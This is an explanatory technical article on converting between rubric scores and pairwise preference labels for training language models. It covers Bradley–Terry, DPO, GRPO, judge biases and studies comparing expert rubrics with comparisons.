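# Deriving rubrics from preferences and preferences from rubrics in language-model training

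## Rubrics and preferences as training signals

Rubrics and preferences are the two main kinds of judgment that developers use to train language models on open-ended tasks. When a task has a checkable answer, as in arithmetic or programming, a computer can compare the model's answer with the known one or run tests on the code. Medical advice and research reports can't be checked this way, so a person or another language model has to judge their quality. A preference records which of two responses to the same prompt is better. A rubric lists what a good response must do, often with a weight on each item, and a judge checks the response against the list. Training turns these judgments into numbers and uses them to adjust the model being trained, called the policy, so that it more often produces responses that are judged good.

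A preference compares whole responses, so it can reflect qualities that nobody thought to write down, but it doesn't include the reasons for the choice. A rubric states its reasons explicitly but covers only what its writer foresaw. Developers often have one kind of judgment and want the other. Whether the conversion works depends on what the numbers assigned to these judgments mean and how training uses them.

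### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label that marks one of them as chosen and the other as rejected. To learn from many such labels, developers need some account of how hidden quality produces visible choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a score, its reward r, and that the probability of a labeler preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

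P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. Equal rewards give A a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 in A's favor raises that to 73%, a gap of 2 to 88%, and a gap of 3 to 95%.

Because the formula uses only the gap between rewards, adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt does not change the result. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats two reward functions as equivalent when the difference between them depends only on the prompt. A reward of 4 has no meaning by itself, since it could belong to an excellent response or to the least bad of several poor ones.

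**Reward models.** A reward model is a language model modified to output a single number, the reward, for a prompt and a response. Training minimizes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over preference pairs, a loss that shrinks as the chosen response's reward rises relative to the rejected one's. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. The trained reward model can score responses that no labeler has seen, and reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards high scores. A KL penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The InstructGPT labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a fair share of what such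 a model learns reflects the labeler rather than the response.

**DPO.** Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a known best solution: the ideal policy takes each response's probability under the starting model, multiplies it by e^(r/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

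r(y) = β · log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

where π is the policy and π₀ the starting model. The extra term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference. What remains contains only probabilities that the two language models can compute, and the reward-model loss becomes a loss on the policy itself. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more force where the policy currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. At the very start π equals π₀ and every pair has the same weight, whether its chosen response is slightly better or far better. The label does not carry that information.

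### Rubrics and rubric scores

Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to put their tacit sense of quality into written criteria. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) sort rubrics by how finely they divide the judgment. A holistic rubric gives one overall verdict, an analytic rubric gives a score on each of several dimensions, and an atomic rubric gives a series of yes-or-no answers. Rubrics for training are often atomic, since a judge can apply "states the dose in milligrams" more consistently than "is clear".

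*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical rubric. The prompt describes a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give him in the first four hours. The standard formula yields 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. Applying the formula and recommending the smaller dose each have a weight of 5. Explaining why the correction is partial has a weight of 4, showing the calculation and using the patient's data have 3 each, and interpreting his base deficit has 2. A seventh criterion, with a weight of −1, penalizes a response that recommends the full amount without mentioning the risk.

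To turn such a list into one number, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, add up the weights of the criteria that the response meets and divide by the highest possible sum:

rubric score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose a response applies the formula and uses the patient's data correctly, but tells the doctor to give all 780 milliequivalents without a warning and meets no other criterion. It earns 5 + 3 − 1 = 7 out of a possible 22, a score of 0.32. The score is low but still above zero, even though the advice could harm the patient, and the 1-point penalty only lowers it from 0.36 to 0.32.

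Details of the formula vary. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, allows between −10 and +10 points per criterion. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) reports that it clips the final score to between 0 and 1. Gunjal and colleagues rephrase errors as things to avoid, such as "avoids misinformation", so that every weight in training is positive. They also tried giving a judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which lets the judge decide how to weigh the criteria. This gave better results overall, but the rating doesn't show how much each criterion contributed.

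The weights are the least well-founded part of this method. In a further test by Gunjal and colleagues, a policy trained with importance labels on the criteria scored 37.2% on a sample of HealthBench, and one trained without them scored 38.8%. A policy trained on only the essential criteria scored lower, at 34.9%. This evidence suggests that the choice of criteria matters more than fine distinctions between their weights.

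### From a rubric score to a preference

A small example shows how the two signals meet. A user asks how much ibuprofen an adult can take for a headache, and the rubric has three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the dose in milligrams | 5 | yes | no |
| Names who should avoid the drug | 3 | no | yes |
| Advises taking it with food | 2 | yes | yes |
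| **Rubric score** | | **0.7** | **0.5** |

Response A scores (5 + 2) / 10 and response B scores (3 + 2) / 10. The rubric therefore ranks A above B, and a developer can record A as chosen and B as rejected.

The judge in this example is pointwise, meaning it evaluates one response at a time. A pairwise judge compares two responses and picks the better one. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* that this choice affects how easily irrelevant features sway a judge. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that pointwise rubric scores imply a preference between any two responses to the prompt, while a pairwise verdict combines all the criteria into one comparison. A reader can't tell from "A is better than B" alone that A lacks the warning about who should avoid the drug.

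Converting rubric judgments into preferences removes some errors. When Xie and colleagues checked GPT-4o's verdicts by hand, they agreed with 90.9% of its criterion judgments by weight, but with 96.0% of the resulting preferences. A mistake on one criterion often doesn't change which of two responses ranks higher. However, their test set included responses built to score very high or very low, which are easier to rank correctly than similar responses.

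Ties are a more basic limit, because two responses with the same score yield no preference pair. The three ibuprofen criteria allow eight patterns of yes and no but only seven different scores, because a response that meets only the dose criterion gets 0.5, the same as B. The two responses tie even though they meet none of the same criteria. Rubrics with few criteria produce many such ties.

The size of the gap between scores also matters. Suppose a developer uses the rubric scores as rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula. The gap between A and B is 0.2, and σ(0.2) is 0.55, so A has only a 55% chance of winning. Even a response that meets every criterion would beat one that meets none only 73% of the time, since the gap between them is 1. If the developer uses the raw points, 7 and 5, without dividing them, A's chance of winning rises to 88%. A ranks above B either way, but the probability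 depends on an arbitrary choice of units that the rubric doesn't determine. The developer therefore has to set a scale before using rubric scores as a preference model.

That scale has to come from people's choices. If labelers chose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time when its advantage was 0.2, the right multiplier would be about 5, because σ(5 × 0.2) is 0.73. *PReMISE* (2026) describes a fuller version, in which a language model scores both responses in each labelled pair from 0 to 10 on every rubric item, and a logistic regression predicts the human label from the differences. The regression is meant to measure how well the items predict preferences, but its coefficients also supply a weight for each item and a common scale for all of them. Using a rubric in this way requires the developer to have preference labels.

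*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), which concerns the ranking of search results, presents a formula from educational testing alongside Bradley–Terry. The formula gives the probability that a text meets criterion c as σ(γ(θ − β)), where θ is the text's hidden quality, β is the criterion's difficulty (the quality at which half of texts would pass), and γ measures how sharply the criterion separates better texts from worse ones. This β is unrelated to the one in DPO. The same θ can also serve as the reward in Bradley–Terry, so answers to criteria and choices between texts both become evidence about one quantity. This assumes that every text can be placed on a single scale of quality. Responses A and B strain that assumption, since each does something useful that the other does not.

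### GRPO and groups with equal rewards

Reinforcement learning can use a rubric score directly, with no preference labels in between. The method in much of the rubric literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics. For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses, 64 in that work. A reward model, a rubric judge or an automatic check gives each one a reward, and GRPO computes

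advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of responses with a negative one. Earlier methods trained a second large model to estimate the expected reward for each prompt. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

If four responses to the ibuprofen prompt score 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.14, so their advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Multiplying all four scores by ten would not change the advantages, so GRPO avoids the scale problem in the Bradley–Terry formula. But dividing by the standard deviation also means that rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 produce the same advantages, so a difference that may be only judge noise can push the policy as hard as a real one.

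If all the responses in a group receive the same reward, whether they are all excellent or all useless, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the gradient from the reward, the direction in which training would move the policy, is then also zero. Only the KL penalty remains, if the developer uses one. The training system *DAPO* (2025) deals with this by discarding prompts on which every response is right or every response is wrong, and sampling more until the batch is full.

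Rubrics help here because they give partial credit. *ARBOR* (2026) measured the effect on models that search for information, where an outcome reward often gives every attempt in a group the same value. Adding rubric scores created a usable difference between attempts in 32–42% of those groups, and the effect was strongest where every attempt had failed. Very short rubrics help less. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) removed prompts with fewer than four criteria because they tended to produce trivial reward patterns.

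The same arithmetic applies to single criteria. If all four ibuprofen responses advise taking the drug with food, that criterion adds 0.2 to every score, and subtracting the mean removes that 0.2. The criterion is saturated, meaning that every sampled response meets it and it no longer distinguishes between them. There is also no effect if no response meets a criterion. For a given group, a rubric of ten criteria can therefore work like a rubric of two, and the two that matter change as the policy improves.

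### From written principles to rubric rewards

Researchers used written criteria to label preference data before they used them directly as rewards. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic wrote 16 principles about avoiding harm. For each comparison, they drew one principle at random and asked a language model which of two responses fitted it better. They used the probabilities the model gave the two options as the label. They combined 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, then trained a reward model on the combined data for use in reinforcement learning.

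Bai and colleagues had already faced the practical problem of how confident a label should be. They found that using probabilities as labels worked much better than using only 0 or 1. When the labelling model reasoned step by step before answering, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and limiting them to between 0.4 and 0.6 gave the best results.

In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) distinguish a constitution, which fixes general criteria before any prompt arrives, from a rubric, which adapts them to the prompt at hand. They also identify an intermediate step, the Rule Based Rewards of Mu and colleagues (2024), which used short written rules directly as rewards for safe behavior.

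In 2025 Gunjal and colleagues extended direct rewards to rubrics for individual prompts. They had language models write rubrics from reference answers for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on 16 responses per prompt. The best version scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, than a policy whose judge gave ratings from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The GPQA-Diamond result is the safer guide because HealthBench also scores by rubric, and GPT-4o-mini judged the responses both in training and on HealthBench.

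Part of the gain came from the reference answers. In a separate comparison on HealthBench, rubrics written with access to those answers led to a score of 35.9%, and rubrics written without them led to 32.0%. A judge given the reference answer but no rubric led to a similar score, 31.7%. With neither, the score was 23.9%.

Developers now connect rubrics and preferences in three ways. They can turn a rubric into preferences by using it to score several responses to a prompt, marking a higher-scoring one as chosen and a lower-scoring one as rejected, and training on the pair. They can turn preferences into a rubric by looking for criteria that reproduce existing labels, either by extracting them from the pairs or by training a model to write them. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), for example, rewards a rubric-writing model when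 its rubric scores the report that people preferred above the one they rejected. Developers can also use comparisons to add criteria while the policy is still training. Rezaei and colleagues have a language model compare the current policy's responses with those of an earlier version and add criteria for useful differences that the rubric does not yet cover.

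## Which signal to collect first

A developer with a fixed budget for expert time has to decide whether the experts should write rubrics and check responses against them, or read pairs of responses and pick the better one. The choice matters because neither signal converts fully into the other.

### What a preference label leaves out

The verdicts on two responses determine which one a rubric favors, but the verdicts can't be inferred from the preference, as the ibuprofen example showed. Xie and colleagues therefore argue for collecting a verdict on each criterion.

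Counting the possibilities shows how much is missing. Take a rubric with four yes-or-no criteria and weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. A response can meet them in 16 different patterns, and several patterns lead to the same score:

| Score in points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patterns | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

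Two responses, A and B, can produce 16 × 16 = 256 ordered pairs of patterns. They tie when their scores are equal, which happens in 26 pairs (the sum of the squares of the numbers in the second row). Each response wins in half of the other 230. The winner can be worked out from all eight verdicts, but knowing only that A won leaves 115 possible pairs of patterns.

These explanations have little in common. In 58 of them, A meets the criterion worth 4 points and B doesn't. In 54, A and B get the same verdict on it, and in 3, A wins even though only B meets it. If all 256 pairs are equally likely, recording the verdicts takes 8 bits, and learning that A won provides about 1.2 of them.

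More comparisons help, but they can't always show which criteria a response meets. Suppose a developer compares one response with 16 others whose patterns of met criteria are known. The developer can work out the response's score from the results, but a score of 5 could come from the criteria worth 4 and 1 or from those worth 3 and 2. Ten of the 16 patterns share their score with another pattern, and no number of comparisons can tell patterns with the same score apart. A developer who starts from preferences alone, without a known rubric, has to discover the criteria as well.

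Turning verdicts into a preference also requires somebody to set weights for the criteria. Without weights, the verdicts settle a pair only when one response meets every criterion the other meets and at least one more. This is true of 130 of the 256 pairs. In another 16, the two responses have identical verdicts. In the remaining 110, each response meets a criterion that the other misses, so either can win depending on the weights.

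*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a question about how to get to a campus. One response names two travel options and mentions the cost, while the other recommends a single option in at most 12 words. The first wins by 0.70 to 0.30 if the criteria about options and cost have more weight, and the scores reverse if the criteria about brevity and a clear choice have more weight. The weights therefore determine the label for a pair like this, although they made little difference to the policies that Gunjal and colleagues trained.

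When a rubric doesn't say how to weigh conflicting criteria, language models tend to choose a trade-off without mentioning it. Pan and colleagues gave six open-weight models the exact verdicts on pairs of responses, told them to name no winner when criteria conflicted, and forbade them to count which response won on more criteria. The models handled every clear case correctly but named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. Whenever a model stuck with its choice after the two responses swapped places, it had chosen the response that won on more criteria. Models with reasoning turned on made this mistake only twice in 9,720 judgments. But reasoning can't supply a trade-off that the rubric lacks. When GPT-6.1-sol judged real text with no stated trade-off, it didn't state the assumption behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. Experts who write criteria should therefore also say how to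 weigh them.

### Preferences that no weighted sum can match

Adding up a rubric's verdicts produces a preference, but it may differ from the preference people would express. For some sets of choices, no weighting of the rubric's criteria can make the two match.

Suppose a user asks a model to draft emails and likes the formal ones brief and the casual ones long. This user prefers "formal and brief" and "casual and long" to both mixtures. A rubric with the criteria "is formal", with weight f, and "is brief", with weight b, gives the four kinds of email these scores:

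| | Brief | Long |
|---|---|---|
| **Formal** | f + b | f |
| **Casual** | b | 0 |

The user's two favorites score f + b and 0, and the two mixtures score f and b, so both pairs total f + b. If both favorites scored higher than both mixtures, their total would be larger, so no values of f and b, even negative ones, can produce the user's ranking. Rating formality and brevity from 0 to 10 doesn't help either, because the totals stay equal whenever the score is one part for tone plus one for length.

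A positive b correctly ranks the brief formal email above the long formal one, but it wrongly ranks the brief casual email above the long casual one. Similarly, any nonzero f gets one comparison right and one wrong. Any nonzero weights therefore get exactly two of the user's four comparisons right, the same as the average for random guessing. A reward model trained on the four preference labels can get all four right, because it can give each kind of email its own reward.

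A rubric can express this preference if its writer notices the pattern and adds a criterion such as "is brief if formal and long if casual". *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a more general fix, in which a response earns credit for a group of criteria only if it meets all of them. "Formal and brief" would be one group and "casual and long" another. Weighted sums also let a response miss a critical criterion and make up the lost points on easier ones, and grouping addresses this too. Both fixes require the writer to know about the interaction in advance, whereas a person labeling pairs only has to react to it.

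It is less clear how often real judgments depart from a weighted sum. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) compares two models of how people combine ratings on several criteria into one overall rating. One is a weighted sum, and the other is a flexible model that assumes only that a better rating on one criterion never lowers the overall rating. On Tripadvisor hotel reviews, the flexible model predicted the overall rating better in every dataset tested and removed up to 69% of the error that a better model could remove. The improvement was small compared with the noise in the ratings, so a weighted sum was still a usable approximation there. The flexible model's assumption rules out cases like the emails, where brevity sometimes helps and sometimes hurts, so the result applies to milder interactions, such as a paper's contribution counting for more when its methods are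 sound.

People also differ in how they combine the same criteria. Kitch and Shah used a simplified model and reviews from ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, to estimate that nearly 16% of decisions on papers would change if every reviewer combined the criteria in the same way. A single set of weights would misrepresent many of those reviewers.

### JudgmentBench

Experts may also use one method more accurately than the other. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 51 practicing lawyers, who had a median of 10 years' experience. The 30 tasks came from a private benchmark by the legal AI company Harvey and included drafting counterarguments to a brief and revising an indemnification clause. Legal experts had already written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task.

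No outside measure of a legal memo's quality exists, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write responses of deliberately different quality. The prompts asked for excellent, good or intermediate work on six dimensions, including analytical depth, precision and completeness. The researchers used the intended order of the three levels as the answer key. Each lawyer alternated between rubric tasks, which involved scoring one response from each level, and comparison tasks, which involved judging all three pairs of such responses. The study collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

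| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the higher-quality response | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The first two rows report a rank correlation and a win rate. For the rank correlation, Yang and colleagues pooled all the judgments on a task and checked how closely the resulting order matched the intended one. A value of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The win rate counts each judgment separately, and guessing would give 0.5.

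Pooling explains why the gap is much larger in the first row. The lawyers made about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels on each task. If each comparison is right 67% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. Pooling doesn't help when a rubric gives excellent and good responses the same average score, because extra graders only make that average more precise. For a developer who plans to buy one label per pair, the relevant figure is the win rate, where comparisons lead by about 13 points.

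Much of that lead may come from length. In 99.3% of the original pairs, the higher-quality response was also the longer one. The researchers therefore brought back 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again, after replacing the weaker response in each pair with a new one that was longer than the excellent response. The excellent response's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. A simple model splits the original advantage into a part L that goes with being longer and a remainder Q:

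win rate before = 50% + Q + L

win rate after = 50% + Q − L

Solving the two equations gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points, so about 66% of the original advantage above chance is associated with length. With length balanced, the excellent response's estimated win rate is 57.0%. The model assumes that being longer helps the excellent response as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the rewriting changed nothing else of importance. The 95% confidence interval is also wide, with the share of the advantage not associated with length running from 6% to 57%. L may reflect quality as well as bias, because a longer memo may cover more of what a client needs. The lawyers didn't apply the rubrics to the rewritten responses, so the size of the gap between the methods on those responses is unknown.

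The rubrics' poor result may likewise be specific to the one supplied set that the study tested. When Yang and colleagues compared scores on individual criteria, about three quarters of the comparisons between responses of different quality were ties. Where the scores differed, the better response was only slightly more likely to score higher. Between excellent and good responses, for example, it got more points in 13.3% of comparisons and fewer in 11.1%. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the items matched one of the six dimensions that the prompts varied, but most of those items concerned completeness, so differences in depth or judgment probably had little effect on the scores. Criteria written to separate strong drafts from weaker ones might do much better.

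The prompts also raised or lowered all six dimensions together, while real drafts are often strong on some dimensions and weak on others, such as thorough but unclear. In another test with mixed profiles, GPT-5.4 as judge had a win rate of 0.58 with comparisons and 0.45 with rubrics, but lawyers didn't judge those responses.

Lawyers with four to seven years of practice preferred the higher-quality response in 74% of comparisons, while those with 20 years or more did so in 56%. If comparisons worked mainly by drawing on expertise that lawyers can't put into words, the most senior lawyers should have gained the most from them. The pattern fits better with the simpler explanation that comparing two responses is easier than scoring one, though senior lawyers may also disagree with the intended ranking of the responses.

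Art experts also agreed with one another more when comparing paintings than when rating them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings on five aesthetic dimensions. Each expert rated paintings from 1 to 5 and compared the same paintings in pairs. Agreement between experts, on a measure where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. But the comparisons didn't fix a scale, a limitation the Bradley–Terry model shares, so the researchers set the scale using ratings of paintings on which the experts largely agreed. Without these anchors, the average difference between two ways of converting the comparisons into scores rose from 0.157 to 0.282 on the five-point scale.

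### Comparing responses on each criterion

A developer can also combine the two methods by asking which response does better on each criterion. Yes-or-no verdicts hide differences of degree. If two programs both "display the chart clearly" but one chart is much easier to read, a judge who checks each program separately will record a tie.

*CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić et al., 2026) tested this approach on human preferences between pairs of computer programs. The judge was Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open-weight model that can read screenshots as well as code. It predicted whether people preferred program A, program B or neither. A judge that always answered A would be right 45% of the time.

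| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge with no criteria | 60.4% |
| Model-written criteria, pointwise | 47.5% to 50.3% |
| Recursive Rubric Decomposition, pointwise | 51.2% to 55.0% |
| Recursive Rubric Decomposition, adapted to pairwise verdicts | 61.8% |
| Full CriterAlign method | 66.3% |

Recursive Rubric Decomposition, an existing method, splits broad criteria into narrower ones and removes those that overlap. The pointwise scores are ranges because the verdicts were combined in several ways. One way was to pass the pointwise verdicts to a final judge that compared the two programs directly, but this reached only 50.3% with the simpler criteria and at most 53.3% with the decomposed ones. So adding a final comparison doesn't explain the jump to 61.8%, which requires the verdicts themselves to be comparative.

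This judge did worse with pointwise criteria than with no criteria, and only 1.4 points better with pairwise criteria. When the programs tie on a criterion, the full method also has a model split it into finer ones and judge again. The method then swaps the order of the programs and drops any verdict that changes. Before this filter, the judge favored the program shown as A on 44.4% of criteria and the one shown as B on 31.5%. Afterwards, the shares were 40.3% and 42.0%.

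The last addition is written guidance about what people value. Li and colleagues set aside a fifth of the dataset, had a model compare the human choices with the judge's predictions, and asked it to describe what the judge tended to miss. This guidance alone raised the judge's score without criteria to 64.4%, so the criteria and their filters account for only about 2 points of the final 66.3%. Writing the guidance also requires preference labels, which a developer who has collected only rubrics won't have.

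Comparative verdicts lose some information too. With four criteria they can form 81 patterns, compared with 256 for separate verdicts, because a tie is recorded the same way whether both responses met the criterion or both failed it. They explain a preference well, but they can't score a response on its own. The method also needs many more model calls than a single overall comparison.

### When a language model makes the comparisons

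Developers often have experts judge a small sample and a language model judge the rest. Models' comparisons also tend to be more repeatable than their separate scores. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) used four model judges to compare 12 systems with a fixed baseline. Its reliability estimates for comparisons had lower bounds of 0.824 and 0.934, both above 0.798, the highest ceiling it measured for pointwise rubric scores. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) estimated that separate scores on two dimensions of advice need about seven judge calls per response to match the reliability of comparisons with 1.6. Separate scores for overall quality were more consistent, so the advantage of comparisons depends on what the judge assesses.

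A repeatable judgment can still be wrong. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, the judges favored the response shown first by 8.6 points, 1.23 times the median difference that such an evaluation is meant to detect. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results balances out this advantage but requires twice as many judgments.

Irrelevant features are harder to remove. Tripathi and colleagues took responses that a model judge had rejected and rewrote them to sound more confident, wordier or more flattering. The judge switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when it scored each response separately. On another set, designed so that the responses were equal in quality, the judges declared a tie in 2% to 7% of comparisons but gave identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases when scoring separately. The four judges were from the older Llama 3 and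 Qwen2.5 families, so the exact rates may not hold for current models.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a related problem with two small OpenAI models. When the models scored two sets of responses separately, the scores differed by an average of only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. The models still picked winners when they had to choose, but their choices often flipped when the researchers repeated the question. A developer who collects preference labels from a model should therefore allow ties and discard pairs whose winner changes when the responses are reordered or the question is repeated.

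### Cost, audit and tacit quality

Comparisons are cheaper to collect first if experts will judge only a few responses per prompt. The times reported in JudgmentBench understate the difference because the lawyers received finished rubrics. A developer without rubrics also has to pay people to write them, and the human-written rubrics that Rezaei and colleagues used averaged 10.4 criteria for a general prompt and 18.0 for an expert one.

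Comparisons save less time over rubrics as the number of responses grows, because scoring n responses takes n judgments, while comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2. At JudgmentBench's median times, three responses take about 14 minutes with a rubric and 6 minutes with comparisons, but six responses take about 28 minutes with either. Comparing only some of the pairs reduces the time, and Zhao and colleagues compared half of them.

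Reinforcement learning also affects the choice, because the policy writes thousands of new responses that no expert will read. A model can apply an existing rubric to them cheaply. Xie and colleagues paid about $2.43 for GPT-4o to produce 3,766 criterion verdicts on 500 responses. They used these verdicts to train a small classifier on the internal activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which then served as the judge throughout a training run. The policy's rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643, compared with 0.594 when the judge was a much slower 8-billion-parameter model that wrote out its verdicts. The $2.43 doesn't cover writing the rubrics, and the training verdicts came from GPT-4o rather than experts. A developer can also use preferences to score new responses, but only after collecting enough preferences to train a reward model or another judge.

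Rubrics are the better signal to collect first when someone will have to check or defend the reward. A doctor who reviews a medical rubric can see that a response lost points for omitting a warning, and can object if the warning was unnecessary. If the reviewers decide that warnings should count for more, the developer can change the weight and recompute every score and preference from the stored verdicts. A developer who had collected only preference labels would have to ask people to judge the pairs again.

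Preferences make more sense when experts recognize good work but struggle to list what makes it good, as with persuasive writing or strategic advice. They also suit tasks where the value of one quality depends on another, as in the email example. But disagreement between experts limits what a rubric generator can learn from their preferences. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, experts who compared research reports agreed on 71.4% of pairs.

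A developer who can't tell which description fits the task can collect both signals on a few dozen prompts. Some experts should write the rubrics and weights, and others should compare the responses without seeing the rubrics. Frequent ties on individual criteria suggest that the criteria are too coarse. If the rubric's winner often differs from the experts' choice, a criterion may be missing, the weights may be wrong, or two criteria may interact. To check the effect of length, the pilot should include some pairs in which the response that seems weaker is longer. Developers should also store every response with its label, so that those who start with preferences can later apply a rubric to the same pairs and check whether the winners match.

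## Turning a rubric into preference pairs

Developers usually turn a rubric into preference pairs by scoring responses from the policy and pairing a high scorer with a low one. They can also ask a stronger model, known as a teacher, to write a good response and a poor one. Either way, the rubric supplies the label, so nobody has to compare the responses by hand.

### Sampling responses and scoring them

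Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, used sampling on instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Their checklists are rubrics made of yes-or-no questions, each with an importance weight from 0 to 100. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model, wrote 130,000 of them by reading responses of varying quality and listing the ways a response could fail. The procedure then has five steps:

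1. The policy, the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes two responses to each instruction.
2. The 72B model scores each response from 0 to 100 on each checklist item. It does this 25 times, and the mean becomes the item's score.
3. If a program can check the item exactly, such as whether the text contains a required word, the program's result (0 or 100) is averaged with the judge's score.
4. The 40% of pairs with the largest gap on any single item stay in the dataset, and the rest drop out.
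5. The response with the higher weighted average becomes the chosen one.

Steps 4 and 5 use different quantities, which can rank the two responses differently. Suppose three items have equal weights, and response A scores 100, 40 and 40 while response B scores 20, 100 and 90. The 80-point gap on the first item could easily get the pair into the dataset. But B becomes the chosen response, because its average is 70 and A's is 60. The policy then learns to prefer the response that did far worse on the item that got the pair selected. A pair in which one response leads by 20 points on every item has twice the overall difference, yet the filter would drop it before this one.

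The method still worked well. The table shows the policy's scores before training and after DPO on pairs from three kinds of labeller. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether responses follow detailed instructions, and the other two benchmarks measure how often a judge prefers the policy's responses to a GPT-4 model's.

| Source of the labels | IFEval (strict) | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
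|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklists | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

In the second row, the same 72B model again gave 25 scores per response, but without a checklist, and the policy got worse on all five benchmarks. The gain therefore comes from the criteria, not from the judge's size or the repeated scoring. The Skywork reward model did much better on AlpacaEval but made the policy worse at following instructions on IFEval and FollowBench.

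Skywork also predicts preference labels better than the checklists. On the hard chat questions of RewardBench, a benchmark of labelled pairs, it picked the preferred response 89.9% of the time, against 80.7% for checklist scores. The gap was wider on safety, 93.0% to 71.4%. Viswanathan and colleagues warn that checklists don't replace safety training. A labeller's accuracy on existing pairs evidently doesn't predict well how much a policy will learn from its labels.

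The gains also depended on the starting model. Training the untuned base model on checklist pairs led to a FollowBench score of 51.7, compared with 55.8 for ordinary supervised fine-tuning on WildChat. Scoring took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors, while the training itself took about 3. Using five scores per item instead of 25 cut the scoring time to 40 hours, with similar results on IFEval and InFoBench but less consistent ones on FollowBench.

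### Selecting pairs by their essential criteria

With only two responses per prompt, the developer has to accept whatever difference there is between them. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 responses per prompt and were much stricter about which ones to pair. Their method, rDPO, trains models that answer questions about images. Each rubric separates essential criteria, which a sound answer must meet, from additional ones, and weights each criterion 1, 2 or 3.

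A judge scores each response on every criterion, giving 0 for no credit, 0.5 for partial credit or 1 for full credit. It does this three times, and the median becomes the response's score on that criterion. If the three scores are 1, 1 and 0, the median is 1, so the stray 0 has no effect, whereas it would lower a mean to 0.67. The response's total is the sum of its criterion scores, each multiplied by the criterion's weight.

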